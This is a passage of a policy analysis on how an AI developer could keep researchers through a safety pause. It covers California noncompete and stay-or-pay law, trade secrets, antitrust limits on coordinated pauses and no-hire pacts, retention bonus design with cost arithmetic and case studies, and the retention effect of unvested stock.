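California law treats a condition against competing differently. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), a retired employee lost his pension under a provision of the pension plan because he had gone to work for a competitor. The California Supreme Court held the provision void, even though it left him free to take the job. CalChamber's *Noncompetition Agreements Generally Prohibited* summarises the resulting rule, which covers penalties for joining a competitor as well as outright bans.

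A developer might let departing researchers keep vesting for a year after they leave, unless they join another AI company. This arrangement closely resembles the pension in *Muggill*, because the former employee loses continuing payments only by competing. A court would probably strike out the condition, even if the developer described the extra vesting as a gift it had no duty to make. The developer could lawfully end vesting for everyone on the day they leave, or continue it for everyone.

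In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), an IBM employee had agreed to return his profits on stock options if he joined a competitor within six months. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the agreement did not violate section 16600 because it restrained him only partly. That reasoning depended on the exception for narrow restraints that the California Supreme Court rejected nine years later in *Edwards*, so a developer should not rely on *Bajorek* now.

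*Muggill* left room for restraints that are necessary to protect trade secrets, and *Edwards* expressly declined to decide whether such an exception exists. An employer could argue that the exception covers researchers with access to unpublished methods. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because the employer would have to explain why an ordinary ban on disclosure isn't enough and overcome the 2024 amendments, which recognise only the exceptions written into the chapter.

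Taking back stock that has already vested is also risky. Once an employee has met the conditions, the stock is usually hers, and demanding it back could breach wage law. (OpenAI dropped exit terms that put vested equity at risk in 2024, after a public outcry.) Such a demand may also breach the stay-or-pay law. Lowenstein Sandler's *California Employers Must Imminently Revisit Their Approach to Signing Bonuses* noted that AB 692 did not specifically mention equity, though a broad reading would include it. The 2026 amendments did not settle the point. A term that cancels unvested shares looks fairly safe, since the leaver hands nothing over, but one that requires her to return shares, or the money from selling them, looks much more like a debt. A repayment term of this kind may also fall outside the exception for bonuses, which is limited to monetary payments.

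### The position outside California

No federal rule bans noncompetes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a ban in 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside before it took effect. The FTC voted in September 2025 to drop its appeals, and the rule was removed from federal regulations in February 2026. The agency can still challenge particular noncompetes as unfair competition, but this is slow and affects one employer at a time.

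Washington State, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters, will ban nearly all noncompetes from 30 June 2027, whatever the employee earns, which will bring its law closer to California's. Currently, an employer there can enforce a noncompete only against people who earn more than a threshold that rises each year, and frontier researchers generally earn far more than that.

Delaware has taken a very different view of stock. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), former partners of a financial firm had lost deferred payments because they competed with it. The Delaware Supreme Court enforced the terms without asking whether they were reasonable, because the partners were free to compete if they gave up the payments. Later that year, in *LKQ v. Rutledge*, the court extended this approach to an ordinary company's RSU agreements. LKQ, which sells vehicle parts, had sued a former plant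 manager to recover his stock proceeds after he joined a competitor.

Many technology companies, including those in San Francisco, are incorporated in Delaware, and their stock plans often choose Delaware law. That choice might let an employer enforce a clause that makes staff in New York or Texas forfeit stock if they compete, but it probably won't for researchers who live and work in California, for the same reasons that apply to noncompetes from other states. Colleagues who work on the same project from different states could therefore face quite different consequences for joining the same rival. Florida and the United Kingdom allow long garden leave, which adds to the difference.

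### What an employer can do after someone leaves

A developer can't stop a researcher from joining a rival, but it can require her to keep its secrets. Nearly every employment contract in the industry includes a duty of confidentiality that continues after the job ends. Such a duty is valid in California if it protects specific secret information.

A confidentiality clause can be void in California if it covers everything the employee learned. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a trading firm's contract permanently barred a former employee from using or disclosing confidential information, which the contract defined extremely broadly. He argued that this kept him from working in securities trading at all. A California appeal court held that the terms together operated as a noncompete and were void. An AI developer that defines its secrets as "all knowledge of model training" would face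 the same problem. A clause that lists particular unpublished data filters, reward designs and training settings is more likely to be enforceable.

Trade secret law also applies without a contract. The owner must show that the information has economic value because others don't generally know it, and that the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Failed experiments can qualify, according to the official comments to the model statute that California adopted, but it is difficult to prove that somebody used or disclosed them.

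Employers have asked courts to assume that a departing employee will misuse trade secrets. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a court can keep someone out of a new job that they could not do without using their old employer's secrets. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court applying Illinois law used the doctrine to delay a PepsiCo manager's work at Quaker Oats, which made a competing sports drink.

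California rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Douglas Whyte, who handled the lock maker Schlage's sales to Home Depot, left to do similar work for its rival Kwikset. Schlage argued that he would inevitably use what he knew about its prices and plans. The appeal court ruled that the doctrine would impose a noncompete on an employee who had never agreed to one. An employer has to show actual or threatened misuse, and knowing a secret while working for a competitor isn't enough. Federal trade secret law similarly lets a court set conditions on someone's new job only on evidence of threatened misuse, and not "merely on the information the person knows".

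An employer has a much stronger case when a departing employee has copied files. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, showed in *Waymo v. Uber* that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 files before he left. In 2017 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Uber, which had since hired him, to keep him away from work on lidar, the laser sensors at issue. Uber settled the following year for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and received a presidential pardon in 2021.

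An employer may have good evidence against a former employee but not enough against the company that hired them. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain secrets about xAI's Grok models and data centres. It claimed that some of them had taken confidential material. In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the employees to steal, or that they had used stolen secrets at OpenAI. The ruling did not decide what happened, but it shows that hiring several people from a competitor does not by itself make the new employer liable, even if some of them allegedly took files.

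Trade secret law mainly protects an AI developer's code, data, documents and model weights. If somebody copies these, download records and careful exit interviews can provide the evidence. A lawsuit rarely makes up for losing the person who left, and, like a leak investigation, it can drive away more staff if they think it is unfair.

### Why developers can't agree not to hire from each other

The leading developers would probably break the law if they all agreed not to recruit from a competitor that had paused, even though such an agreement would reduce many of these problems. The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, protects competition for workers as well as for customers, and an agreement among employers not to hire each other's staff suppresses that competition.

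Between about 2005 and 2009, Silicon Valley companies including Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe, Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm agreed, mostly in pairs, not to make unsolicited approaches to one another's employees. The Justice Department sued in 2010, and the companies agreed to stop. About 64,000 employees then brought a class action, *In re High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*, arguing that the agreements had held down their pay. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm settled for $20 million. The other four offered $324.5 million, but Judge Lucy Koh rejected that as too low, and they eventually paid $415 million.

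The agreements mainly stopped recruiters from calling employees and telling them what they could earn elsewhere. Employees could still apply for jobs on their own. Even a narrow promise not to contact a paused rival's researchers could therefore cause the same legal trouble as a full ban on hiring them.

In January 2025, the FTC and the Justice Department issued guidelines on how antitrust law applies to workers, warning that agreements not to recruit or hire can be crimes even if informal, and that exchanging pay information with competitors can also be unlawful. Prosecutors have struggled to win such cases before juries. In 2022, for example, a jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive of conspiring not to recruit other companies' employees. But civil claims require less proof, and a class of frontier researchers could claim very large losses because their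 pay is so high.

Courts are more lenient towards a no-hire term that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. In a separate federal case between Aya and AMN, the companies in the nurse recruiters' dispute, the Ninth Circuit in 2021 allowed such a term because it supported a collaboration to supply nurses to hospitals. The court weighed the term's effects instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Developers pausing together might argue that a no-hire term likewise supports their safety project. They would have to show why the pause needed the term and that the pause itself was lawful. They would also face California's section 16600, which since 2024 has covered contracts that restrain people who never signed them. That year, the state's attorney general used it against no-hire terms in a home care business's client contracts, and the settlement included $500,000 in penalties.

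An agreement to pause raises an antitrust question even if it doesn't mention hiring, because competitors that jointly stop developing better products have, on the face of it, agreed to limit competition. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when one developer's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer should pause certain work and the others should do the same. They considered versions that rely on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor or a legal requirement. They thought the scheme was promising but named antitrust law as a major obstacle.

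The antitrust risk depends heavily on how developers arrange the pause. If each one decides independently to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. A written pact between the leading companies carries the most risk, particularly if they discuss release dates, prices or pay while drafting it. A statute that required everyone to stop would remove most of the risk. Without one, companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance and say whether it intends to challenge the plan, though a favourable answer would not prevent private lawsuits.

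A company can also lawfully decide on its own not to recruit from a paused competitor, as long as it has no understanding with anyone else. But it can reverse that decision at any time, so a developer that is about to pause can't count on it.

The table below shows how each tool stands in California, taking the stay-or-pay rules as they apply to contracts made from 1 January 2027.

| Tool | Status in California | Main condition or doubt |
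|---|---|---|
| Noncompete for an employee, however short | Unlawful | Sellers of a business are an exception |
| Bonus paid on the retention date or in instalments | Lawful | The leaver has nothing to repay |
| Advance bonus that a new or current employee must repay on resigning | Lawful | Must meet all five conditions, including the two-year limit |
| Charging a leaver for visa costs or a replacement | Unlawful | Applies at every level of pay |
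| Loss of unvested stock on resigning | Lawful | Must not depend on where the employee goes next |
| Loss of stock or pay for joining a competitor | Unlawful | A trade-secret exception is possible but doubtful |
| Reclaiming vested stock, or the proceeds, from someone who resigns | Unsettled | May breach wage law and the stay-or-pay law |
| Ban on recruiting former colleagues | Unsettled | Probably void, with some doubt about senior executives |
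| Duty to keep specific information secret | Lawful | Void if broad enough to keep someone out of the field |
| Court order blocking a new job because of what someone knows | Unlawful | The employer needs evidence of actual or threatened misuse |
| Garden leave that the employee can't end early | Unsettled | May amount to a noncompete |
| Agreement with a competitor not to hire its staff | Unlawful | A term that supports a legitimate joint project may survive |
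| Agreement with competitors to pause together | Unsettled | Antitrust risk depends on its form and on government involvement |

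## Setting a retention bonus

A developer can announce a retention bonus on the same day as a pause, which makes it the quickest of these tools to use. It's also an easy way to waste money, because most of the people who collect the bonus would have stayed without it. The waste depends on whom the developer pays, how much, in what form and on what condition.

### Who receives it

The cheapest approach is to pay only the people described earlier, whose know-how a rival would value most and who have little reason to stay. But the list won't stay secret. California employers can't forbid staff to discuss their pay, so colleagues will soon work out who is on it. Those chosen will realize they can probably ask for more, and the rest will infer that the company is less worried about losing them.

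Paying everyone in the halted teams is easier to explain and defend. But which team people are on is a poor guide to whether they have outside offers. This rule would leave out an engineer on a team that is still working who knows how to rescue a failing training run, and it would pay junior staff whom no rival is trying to hire. Paying the whole company avoids arguments about who deserves a bonus, but it is enormously expensive.

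### How large it should be

In the earlier example, a one-year pause made leaving worth $250,000 more to the researcher than staying. A bonus of $300,000 would keep her, but $200,000 would not. The gap differs for each of her colleagues, so if the developer offers everyone the same bonus, it will overpay some and offer too little to keep others.

A bonus set individually can better match what a researcher needs to stay, but the best evidence of that amount is an outside offer. Paying more to people with offers gives others a reason to seek them, and some will accept the offers they get. A few bands based on role and seniority are a reasonable compromise.

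Many employers in other industries set the bonus as a percentage of salary. That works badly for AI researchers, who often get most of their pay in stock. A 25% bonus on a $500,000 salary is $125,000, half of what the researcher in the example needs.

### Cash or stock

Unlike cash, a bonus of a fixed number of shares loses value if investors dislike the pause and the share price falls. The researcher's unvested stock loses value at the same time, which is when the developer most needs the bonus to work.

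Stock does save cash, which matters to a company still paying for idle chips, and it gives staff a share in the gains if the pause turns out well. A developer can also promise a dollar amount and convert it into shares on the payment date. The employee then knows the bonus's dollar value in advance, while existing shareholders give up a larger part of the company if the share price has fallen. Letting each person choose between cash and stock costs little extra and suits people who differ in how much risk they will accept.

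### In advance or afterwards

A bonus paid up front is more persuasive than a promised one, particularly to staff who doubt that management will keep its word. But California limits how much of an advance payment a developer can reclaim from someone who leaves.

If a developer pays a retention bonus in a single sum at the end, a researcher who leaves early loses all of it, whereas with instalments she has less to lose after each payment. Suppose the developer promises $800,000 over two years. A researcher who resigns after eighteen months loses the full $800,000 if it was due at the end, but only $200,000 if she has been receiving $100,000 each quarter. Instalments are still often the better choice, because many people put little value on money that is two years away, and regular payments show researchers that the company pays what it promised.

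### A fixed date or the end of the pause

A bonus with a fixed payment date is easy to value, but the date is likely to come before the pause ends. Suppose a developer pauses in January and promises a bonus to everyone who stays until 30 June. If the pause lasts until October, the staff will have their money by July and no bonus to lose by leaving in the remaining three months. The developer can offer another bonus, but it will then be negotiating with people who know it needs them and may come to expect a new offer each time the pause is extended.

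A much later date creates other problems. If the pause lasts only six weeks, a two-year bonus mostly pays people for ordinary work. The late date also suggests to staff that management privately expects a long halt.

The developer could instead pay the bonus when the pause ends. This covers any delay, but a researcher can't easily tell what the promise is worth, because she and the developer both have to guess how long the pause will last. Suppose the developer offers $1 million to everyone still employed when the halted run restarts. If that takes three months, the bonus is worth $4 million a year to her. If it takes three years, it is worth about $333,000 a year. If a rival's job is worth $600,000 a year more to her before counting the bonus, the bonus outweighs the rival's offer only if the pause lasts less than twenty months.

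Paying a bonus at restart also creates a safety problem. Some pauses end only when new safeguards pass their tests. If the people who run those tests each collect $1 million on the day the run restarts, they have a strong financial reason to pass the safeguards. A developer should therefore not offer this kind of bonus to anyone who helps decide on the restart.

The developer also has to define the end of the pause. In 2026, OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August while still holding back smaller experimental ones, so staff could have argued about whether the pause was over. The terms should cover what happens if the developer abandons the halted project. If nobody would be paid in that case, staff will discount the promise heavily.

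Paying by the month avoids much of this. For example, a developer could credit each researcher with $50,000 for every month of the pause and hold each credit for six months before paying it. Someone who resigns at the end of the tenth month has received $200,000 and gives up $300,000. If the run restarts at that point, the credits stop and the developer pays the remaining $300,000 over the next six months, so the amount a researcher would lose by leaving falls gradually instead of all at once. Because the bonus grows with the pause, nobody needs to guess how long the pause will last. The bonus gives researchers little reason to stay in the first month or two, but that is when they are least likely to resign over the pause. The developer can't know the total cost in advance, though it can set a limit.

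### What each prevented departure costs

Suppose a developer offers 200 people a bonus of $1 million each for staying, and this reduces the number who leave from 40 to 20. The developer pays $180 million to the 180 who stay, or $9 million for each departure prevented. Of the $180 million, $160 million goes to people who would have stayed anyway.

In general, the cost of each departure prevented is

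B × (N − L₁) ÷ (L₀ − L₁)

B is the bonus, N the number of eligible people, L₀ the number who would leave without the bonus and L₁ the number who leave despite it. The result depends heavily on how many people would have stayed anyway. The table fixes the bonus at $1 million for 200 eligible people and assumes that it always retains half of those who would otherwise have left.

| Would have stayed anyway | Leave without the bonus | Leave with the bonus | Total cost | Cost per departure prevented |
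|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 20 | 10 | $190 million | $19 million |
| 160 | 40 | 20 | $180 million | $9 million |
| 120 | 80 | 40 | $160 million | $4 million |
| 80 | 120 | 60 | $140 million | $2.3 million |
| 40 | 160 | 80 | $120 million | $1.5 million |

A bonus is therefore poor value when few people want to leave and much better value when many do. A developer can get the same improvement by choosing recipients carefully. If it could identify and exclude 100 of the 160 people who would have stayed anyway, it would pay only 80 people to prevent the same 20 departures, and the cost of preventing each one would fall from $9 million to $4 million.

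The return on raising the bonus is usually lower than the average return on the bonus. Suppose an increase to $1.5 million would keep five more people. The developer would then pay 185 people a total of $277.5 million, which is $97.5 million more than before. That is $19.5 million for each of the five, because everyone else gets the increase too.

Nobody can observe L₀ once the bonus exists, so the developer has to estimate it, starting from ordinary attrition. Based on SignalFire's 2025 figures, a group of 200 would lose about 22 people a year at Anthropic and 36 at OpenAI. If a $1 million bonus halved those losses, each departure prevented would cost about $17 million at Anthropic's rate and $10 million at OpenAI's. A long pause would presumably raise attrition and lower this cost. SignalFire's figures are old, so a developer should use its own recent resignation data if it can.

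Whether $9 million is too much depends on who leaves. According to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI scraps six-month equity cliff for new hires*, companies including Meta, Google and Anthropic have offered pay packages that can be worth $100 million or more. If a rival would pay that much for a researcher, $9 million to keep her is cheap. But few of 200 eligible people are likely to get such an offer. For most of the others, the developer would do better to let some leave and replace them, if it can still hire during a pause.

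### OpenAI's awards of August 2025

OpenAI's best-known retention bonus was a response to recruiting by rivals, not to a pause. Meta had been hiring OpenAI researchers, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. The day before OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman told staff on Slack about a "special one-time award", citing "movement in the market". Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent* that the award went to researchers and software engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety. About 1,000 people were eligible, roughly a third of the full-time workforce.

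The amounts are less certain than the list of teams, because they come from press reports and OpenAI declined to comment. The most sought-after researchers were to get mid-single-digit millions of dollars, and engineers would get hundreds of thousands on average. The company would pay quarterly for two years in cash, stock or a mix, as each person chose. NDTV gave the same range and schedule, crediting The Verge. HR Grapevine cited a separate Wall Street Journal report that some employees received millions.

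According to press reports, about a third of OpenAI's staff received bonuses, and the amounts varied with role and seniority. These reports contradict social media posts claiming that every employee would receive $1.5 million.

OpenAI has not published the terms, but quarterly payments make little sense unless people who leave lose the rest. If the first of the eight payments came three months after OpenAI announced the awards, about half the money had been paid when it announced its RL halt in August 2026. A researcher with a $4 million award would have received $2 million and, if leaving meant losing the rest, had another $2 million to lose. The awards may have helped OpenAI keep researchers through its 2026 pauses, even though it designed them for something else. Everyone's last payment would come at about the same time, in the second half of 2027.

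No public count shows how many recipients later left. Zeki Data's hiring ratio for OpenAI covers all of 2025, so it doesn't separate the months before the award from those after it, or recipients from other staff. The award didn't end the competition for staff. Four months later, HR Grapevine reported that OpenAI had dropped its rule that new employees must work for six months before any stock vests. Only OpenAI could judge whether the award worked, by comparing resignations in the eligible teams with those elsewhere in the company. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because the eligible teams were the ones rivals were recruiting from.

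### Diablo Canyon

Much better records exist for Diablo Canyon, California's last operating nuclear power plant. In June 2016 its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), announced it would close the two reactors when their licences expired in November 2024 and August 2025. The plant needed skilled operators until the end, but they had good reason to look for other jobs or retire. The local newspaper New Times reported that PG&E's lawyer, William Manheim, told the state regulator the plant could manage 14% attrition among skilled workers but that more would be a serious challenge. Many of the most experienced people could already retire without losing any money.

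PG&E proposed paying every employee 25% of base salary for each year they stayed. A first tier would cover the four years to August 2020, and a second the three years to August 2023 (Turner, 2023, *Diablo Canyon Power Plant Operations Assessment Report*). PG&E estimated the cost at $352.1 million, assuming it would retain about 1,500 people.

The regulator had to decide how much of this money would go to people who would have stayed anyway. Its own consumer advocates objected to charging customers for the first tier, which would cost $191.6 million, but broadly supported the second. The campaign group Californians for Green Nuclear Power thought the programme unnecessary, except perhaps for a few hard-to-fill jobs. In January 2018 the regulator cut the payment to 15% of salary. California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Approves Retirement of Diablo Canyon Nuclear Power Plant* (2018)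 put the cost of the smaller programme at $211.3 million. Based on its conversations with staff, the plant's independent safety committee thought 15% was too low. Later that year the legislature passed a law ordering the regulator to approve full funding (Public.Law, *Public Utilities Code section 712.7*), and the rate returned to 25%.

The programme cost $347.4 million in the end, including an estimate for its last year. PG&E's *Diablo Canyon Power Plant Employee Retention Program* (2023) reports that more than 90% of eligible employees fulfilled the first agreement and nearly 97% took part in the second. The first figure is evidence of retention, but the second measures only how many people signed up, which nearly anyone who planned to stay would do. If the losses under the first agreement were spread evenly over four years, they came to less than 3% a year, far below the 14% that Manheim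 thought manageable. But PG&E does not explain how it counted people who joined or retired partway through, and it was asking for more money when it published the figures. The safety committee separately found that most operators and instrument technicians had stayed.

Nobody knows how many would have stayed without the bonus, because PG&E offered it to everyone. If it prevented 300 departures over seven years, it cost about $1.2 million per departure prevented, or about $3.5 million if it prevented only 100. Paying everyone may have been too generous. In 2022, while the retention programme was running, PG&E also paid about 22 people at the plant to leave through voluntary severance.

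In September 2022 a new state law made it possible for the reactors to keep running until 2029 and 2030. The bonus agreements were due to expire in August 2023, and PG&E asked for another $407.1 million to cover the extra years. It proposed four shorter commitments, partly because 23% of the workforce could already retire and might not promise to stay until 2030. Under the two longest, anyone who left early would have to refund everything they had received in that period. California has since passed limits on repayment that rule out full refunds of this kind.

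PG&E also treated a move to another job within the company as a departure, which makes sense for a plant that needs to keep its operators. A developer moving capabilities researchers into safety work would need the opposite rule, or the researchers would lose their bonuses by doing what the company asked.

Retention bonuses would probably cost more for AI researchers than they did at Diablo Canyon, where the payment came to about $41,000 a person in the forecast for 2024. Many of the staff there would have had to leave California to find another job in nuclear power, while AI researchers have rival employers nearby.

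### The Space Shuttle

Contractors for NASA, the US space agency, offered retention bonuses with no fixed date. In 2004 the US government decided to retire the Space Shuttle in 2010, but NASA needed experienced people to fly it safely until then. Congress stopped the agency from laying off large numbers of its own staff. The contractors' employees had no such protection, and their employers offered completion bonuses to those who stayed until their part of the work was finished.

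*Space Shuttle*, a 2005 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that NASA and its main Shuttle contractor already expected difficulty keeping critical staff who saw no career beyond the Shuttle's retirement. It was also unclear whether the federal budget would have money for retention bonuses. In testimony the same year, GAO warned that delay in dealing with the problem could stretch budgets and cause NASA to miss its schedules.

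GAO wrote this years before the contractors paid the completion bonuses, so it doesn't establish what they cost in total or how many people they kept. The Shuttle example is more useful for showing how to time a bonus. The last Shuttle flew in July 2011, after the planned retirement date, so a bonus payable in 2010 would have run out with flights still to come. A bonus that depended on finishing the work covered the delay.

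Shuttle workers knew their programme was ending for good. A researcher at a paused developer can usually expect to return to her old work, so she should cost less to keep, as long as she believes the pause will end.

### How a bonus fails

Sometimes a bonus only postpones resignations until just after the payment date. If ten of the 20 people kept in the example leave the following month, the developer has paid $18 million for each of the ten who remain. The delay may still have been worth the money if the run has restarted by then and some of what the departing researchers know is out of date. An early sign that people plan to leave is that they stop volunteering for projects that continue past the payment date. The developer should compare resignations in the two months after each payment with those in the two months before. Staggering the payments helps because people who leave one at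 a time are less likely to take a whole team with them.

In 2017 Robert Budnitz, a member of Diablo Canyon's safety committee, doubted that the retention bonuses would keep the plant's best people through its last year, the local radio station KCBX reported. The people with the best outside options have the most to gain from leaving before their colleagues start looking for jobs.

Rivals can also buy out the bonuses of the people they want for much less than the developer spends on the whole scheme. In the example, the developer spends $180 million on 180 people, but a rival that wants ten of them can match their bonuses for $10 million. The rival can avoid even that expense by agreeing terms with them now and waiting until the developer has paid their bonuses. A $1 million bonus hardly matters next to a $100 million package. Outside offers that include a payment equal to the unpaid bonus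 are a sign of buyouts, and leavers will often mention them if asked. Raising everyone's bonus in response is very expensive, so the developer would do better to negotiate individually with the few people the rival wants.

Staff who don't get a bonus may resent it enough to leave. At a paused AI developer, they might include the engineers and safety researchers who are doing most of the work while the recipients wait. The clearest signs of trouble are resignations outside the eligible group and a rush of requests to transfer into it. The developer should weigh these departures against the ones the bonus prevented. If the bonus keeps 20 capabilities researchers but drives out five safety researchers on whom the restart depends, the pause will probably last longer, and the developer will have to keep paying everyone else to stay.

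## Using unvested stock to keep people

When a pause begins, researchers already hold unvested stock that the company granted when it hired them or at their last pay review. It is often the largest sum they would give up by leaving.

### One grant, month by month

Suppose a developer grants a new researcher $4 million of stock that vests in equal monthly parts over four years. About $83,000 vests each month. If the share price doesn't change, she has $3 million unvested after 12 months and $1.5 million after 30. A rival that wants to replace all of her unvested stock has to match whatever amount is left when she moves.

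Many technology companies offset this decline with refresh grants, which are smaller yearly awards to existing staff. If the researcher gets a $1 million refresh grant after 12 months and another after 24, each vesting over four years, she still has $3 million unvested at month 30. A developer that skips a refresh to save money during a pause therefore makes its staff cheaper to hire away.

If the share price falls 30% during a pause that begins after her first year, her $3 million of unvested stock falls to $2.1 million, and a rival can buy her out for $900,000 less. The stock that vests each year drops from $1 million to $700,000, which amounts to a pay cut just as her work has become less interesting. If investors expect the rival to gain from the pause, the rival's shares may rise, making its own stock offers more attractive.

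Some employees hold options instead of RSUs. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, so its holder gains only the amount by which the market price exceeds the exercise price. If the shares trade at $100 and the exercise price is $80, then after a 30% fall to $70, exercising the option would bring no gain. But early staff at a company that has grown enormously have very low exercise prices, so the value of their options rises and falls almost exactly as the share price does.

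### Which way a pause moves the share price

Investors have good reasons to value a developer less if it pauses alone. Anthropic wrote in its IPO prospectus that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models, according to Financial Express' investor guide *Anthropic IPO*. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported. At that pace, a developer that released nothing new for a year would be selling models that many customers had stopped using. It would also keep paying for idle chips. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and it owes that money however its business performs.

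A delay alone doesn't justify a 30% fall, though. If investors discount future profits by 10% a year, a plausible rate for a risky company, delaying all profits by six weeks makes the company worth about 1% less, and delaying them by a year makes it worth about 9% less. For the price to fall 30%, investors would have to believe that the developer was permanently losing customers or staff to its rivals. Retention therefore also affects the share price. If investors see researchers leaving, they have a reason to sell, and the lower price makes the next researcher easier to hire away.

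The share price could also hold steady or rise during a pause. Anthropic warned investors that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Some investors may therefore welcome a pause that makes an incident less likely. Others may take the pause as a sign that the next model is unusually capable. If all the leading developers paused together, none would lose customers to a newer model, and their existing models would earn money for longer.

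How well unvested stock keeps people during a pause depends largely on whether investors expected the pause. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, in the newsletter thezvi, concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own. Five weeks after filing the prospectus, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run while its rivals carried on.

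It is too early to tell from Anthropic's share price how investors respond to a pause, because the shares had traded for less than two weeks when news of the delay came. They had already fallen 21% before the news, from an opening price of $111.50 on 19 November to a close of $88.30 the next day. In MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the investor Michael Kramer pointed to the large number of shares that insiders could soon sell. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reported that AI shares were also falling generally.

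OpenAI's shares have no daily price. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but Sam Altman has signalled that the listing won't go ahead for now, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The share price changes mainly when investors put in money or the company arranges a staff sale, so a pause may not affect the official price for months. In the meantime, staff who think the pause has hurt the company will value their stock below that price.

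### Research on equity and turnover

The clearest evidence that unvested stock keeps people comes from companies whose executives suddenly had less of it. In the mid-2000s, a new American accounting rule was about to make companies record the cost of unvested options. More than 700 companies avoided the expense by letting their executives' options vest early. In *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, Torsten Jochem, Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner (2018) found that the rate of voluntary departures among chief executives at these companies then rose from about 6% to 19%. The early vesting probably caused much of the rise, because the accounting deadline prompted it rather than anything the executives had done.

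Like leading AI researchers, chief executives take most of their pay in equity and are often already rich. But they tend to be older, so some of those who left may have retired once they had no unvested stock to stay for. They also have few equivalent jobs to move to, while a researcher in San Francisco has several, which suggests that removing her unvested stock would matter at least as much.

In *The Option to Quit* (2018), Serdar Aldatmaz, Paige Ouimet and Edward Van Wesep studied ordinary employees at companies that gave large option grants to much of their workforce. They used unexpected changes in the value of the unvested options to test whether the options themselves affected turnover. Turnover fell in the years following a grant, but in the third year after the year of the grant it rose by about as much as it had fallen in total until then. The grants therefore mostly delayed departures.

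Suppose a group normally loses ten people a year. With a grant, it loses eight a year for three years and then 16 in the fourth, so it loses 40 people over the four years either way. That would disappoint most employers, but a pausing developer mainly needs people to stay until work restarts, and delaying departures by two or three years would cover any pause so far. The grants in the study were also worth far less to each person than a frontier researcher's stock, so the results may understate how well a multimillion-dollar grant keeps someone. But a rival is far more likely to compensate a researcher than an office worker for the stock they lose by leaving.

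Inventors are probably the closest match to AI researchers. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein compared American companies that listed on the stock market with others that filed to list and then withdrew. Companies often withdraw because the market drops after they file, so he used Nasdaq movements in the two months after each filing to separate the effect of listing from other differences between the companies. Inventors at companies that listed were 18% more likely to leave than those at companies that remained private. Those who stayed produced patents that later inventors cited less, although the listed companies also attracted new inventors.

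An 18% increase would raise Anthropic's departures from about 11 to 13 a year for every 100 employees, based on the loss rate that SignalFire's older data imply. Departures may rise because people can finally sell their stock, or because managers who answer to public shareholders choose safer projects, which gives ambitious inventors a reason to leave. Anthropic's staff had been able to sell some shares before the listing, so the listing changed their position less abruptly than it would have at most of Bernstein's companies.

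### Stock pay at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal calculated in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees, more than at any other large technology startup before going public. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock pay that year, which is consistent with that average. The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee receives, because a few very large awards can raise it substantially.

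OpenAI has also made its stock vest sooner. New employees once had to work for 12 months before any of it vested. The company cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and removed it in December, so that people could take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they had earned any stock. xAI reportedly made a similar change.

A researcher who has a $4 million grant and resigns after six months leaves with nothing if there is a 12-month wait, but keeps $500,000 if there isn't. OpenAI's newest staff therefore have slightly less reason to stay, but moving there has also become less risky. Any paused developer that competes with OpenAI for staff has to take this into account, because even researchers who are unsure about moving can try OpenAI for a few months and still be paid in full for that time.

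Before a company goes public, its employees can usually sell shares only when it arranges a sale. Early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold an estimated $14 billion of shares over five years, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). OpenAI held at least eight of these sales, and its employees received more than $9 billion from them. These sales remove one reason to leave, the frustration of owning valuable shares but being unable to use them to pay a tax bill or buy a house. But they also give people enough money to stop working for somebody else.

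### Stock pay at Anthropic

Most of Anthropic's RSUs vest over four years of service. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explained that these RSUs also required the company to list on the stock market, so service alone did not turn them into shares. The listing in November 2026 met that condition for everyone at once.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that employees had completed only a small part of the service their RSUs require. If the listing had happened on 30 June, the company would have recorded $2.9 billion of cost for service already given, with another $23.7 billion to follow over an average of about 2.1 years. Most of the RSUs would therefore still be unvested partway through a one-year pause. The figures use the stock's value when Anthropic granted it, so they don't show what employees would lose today.

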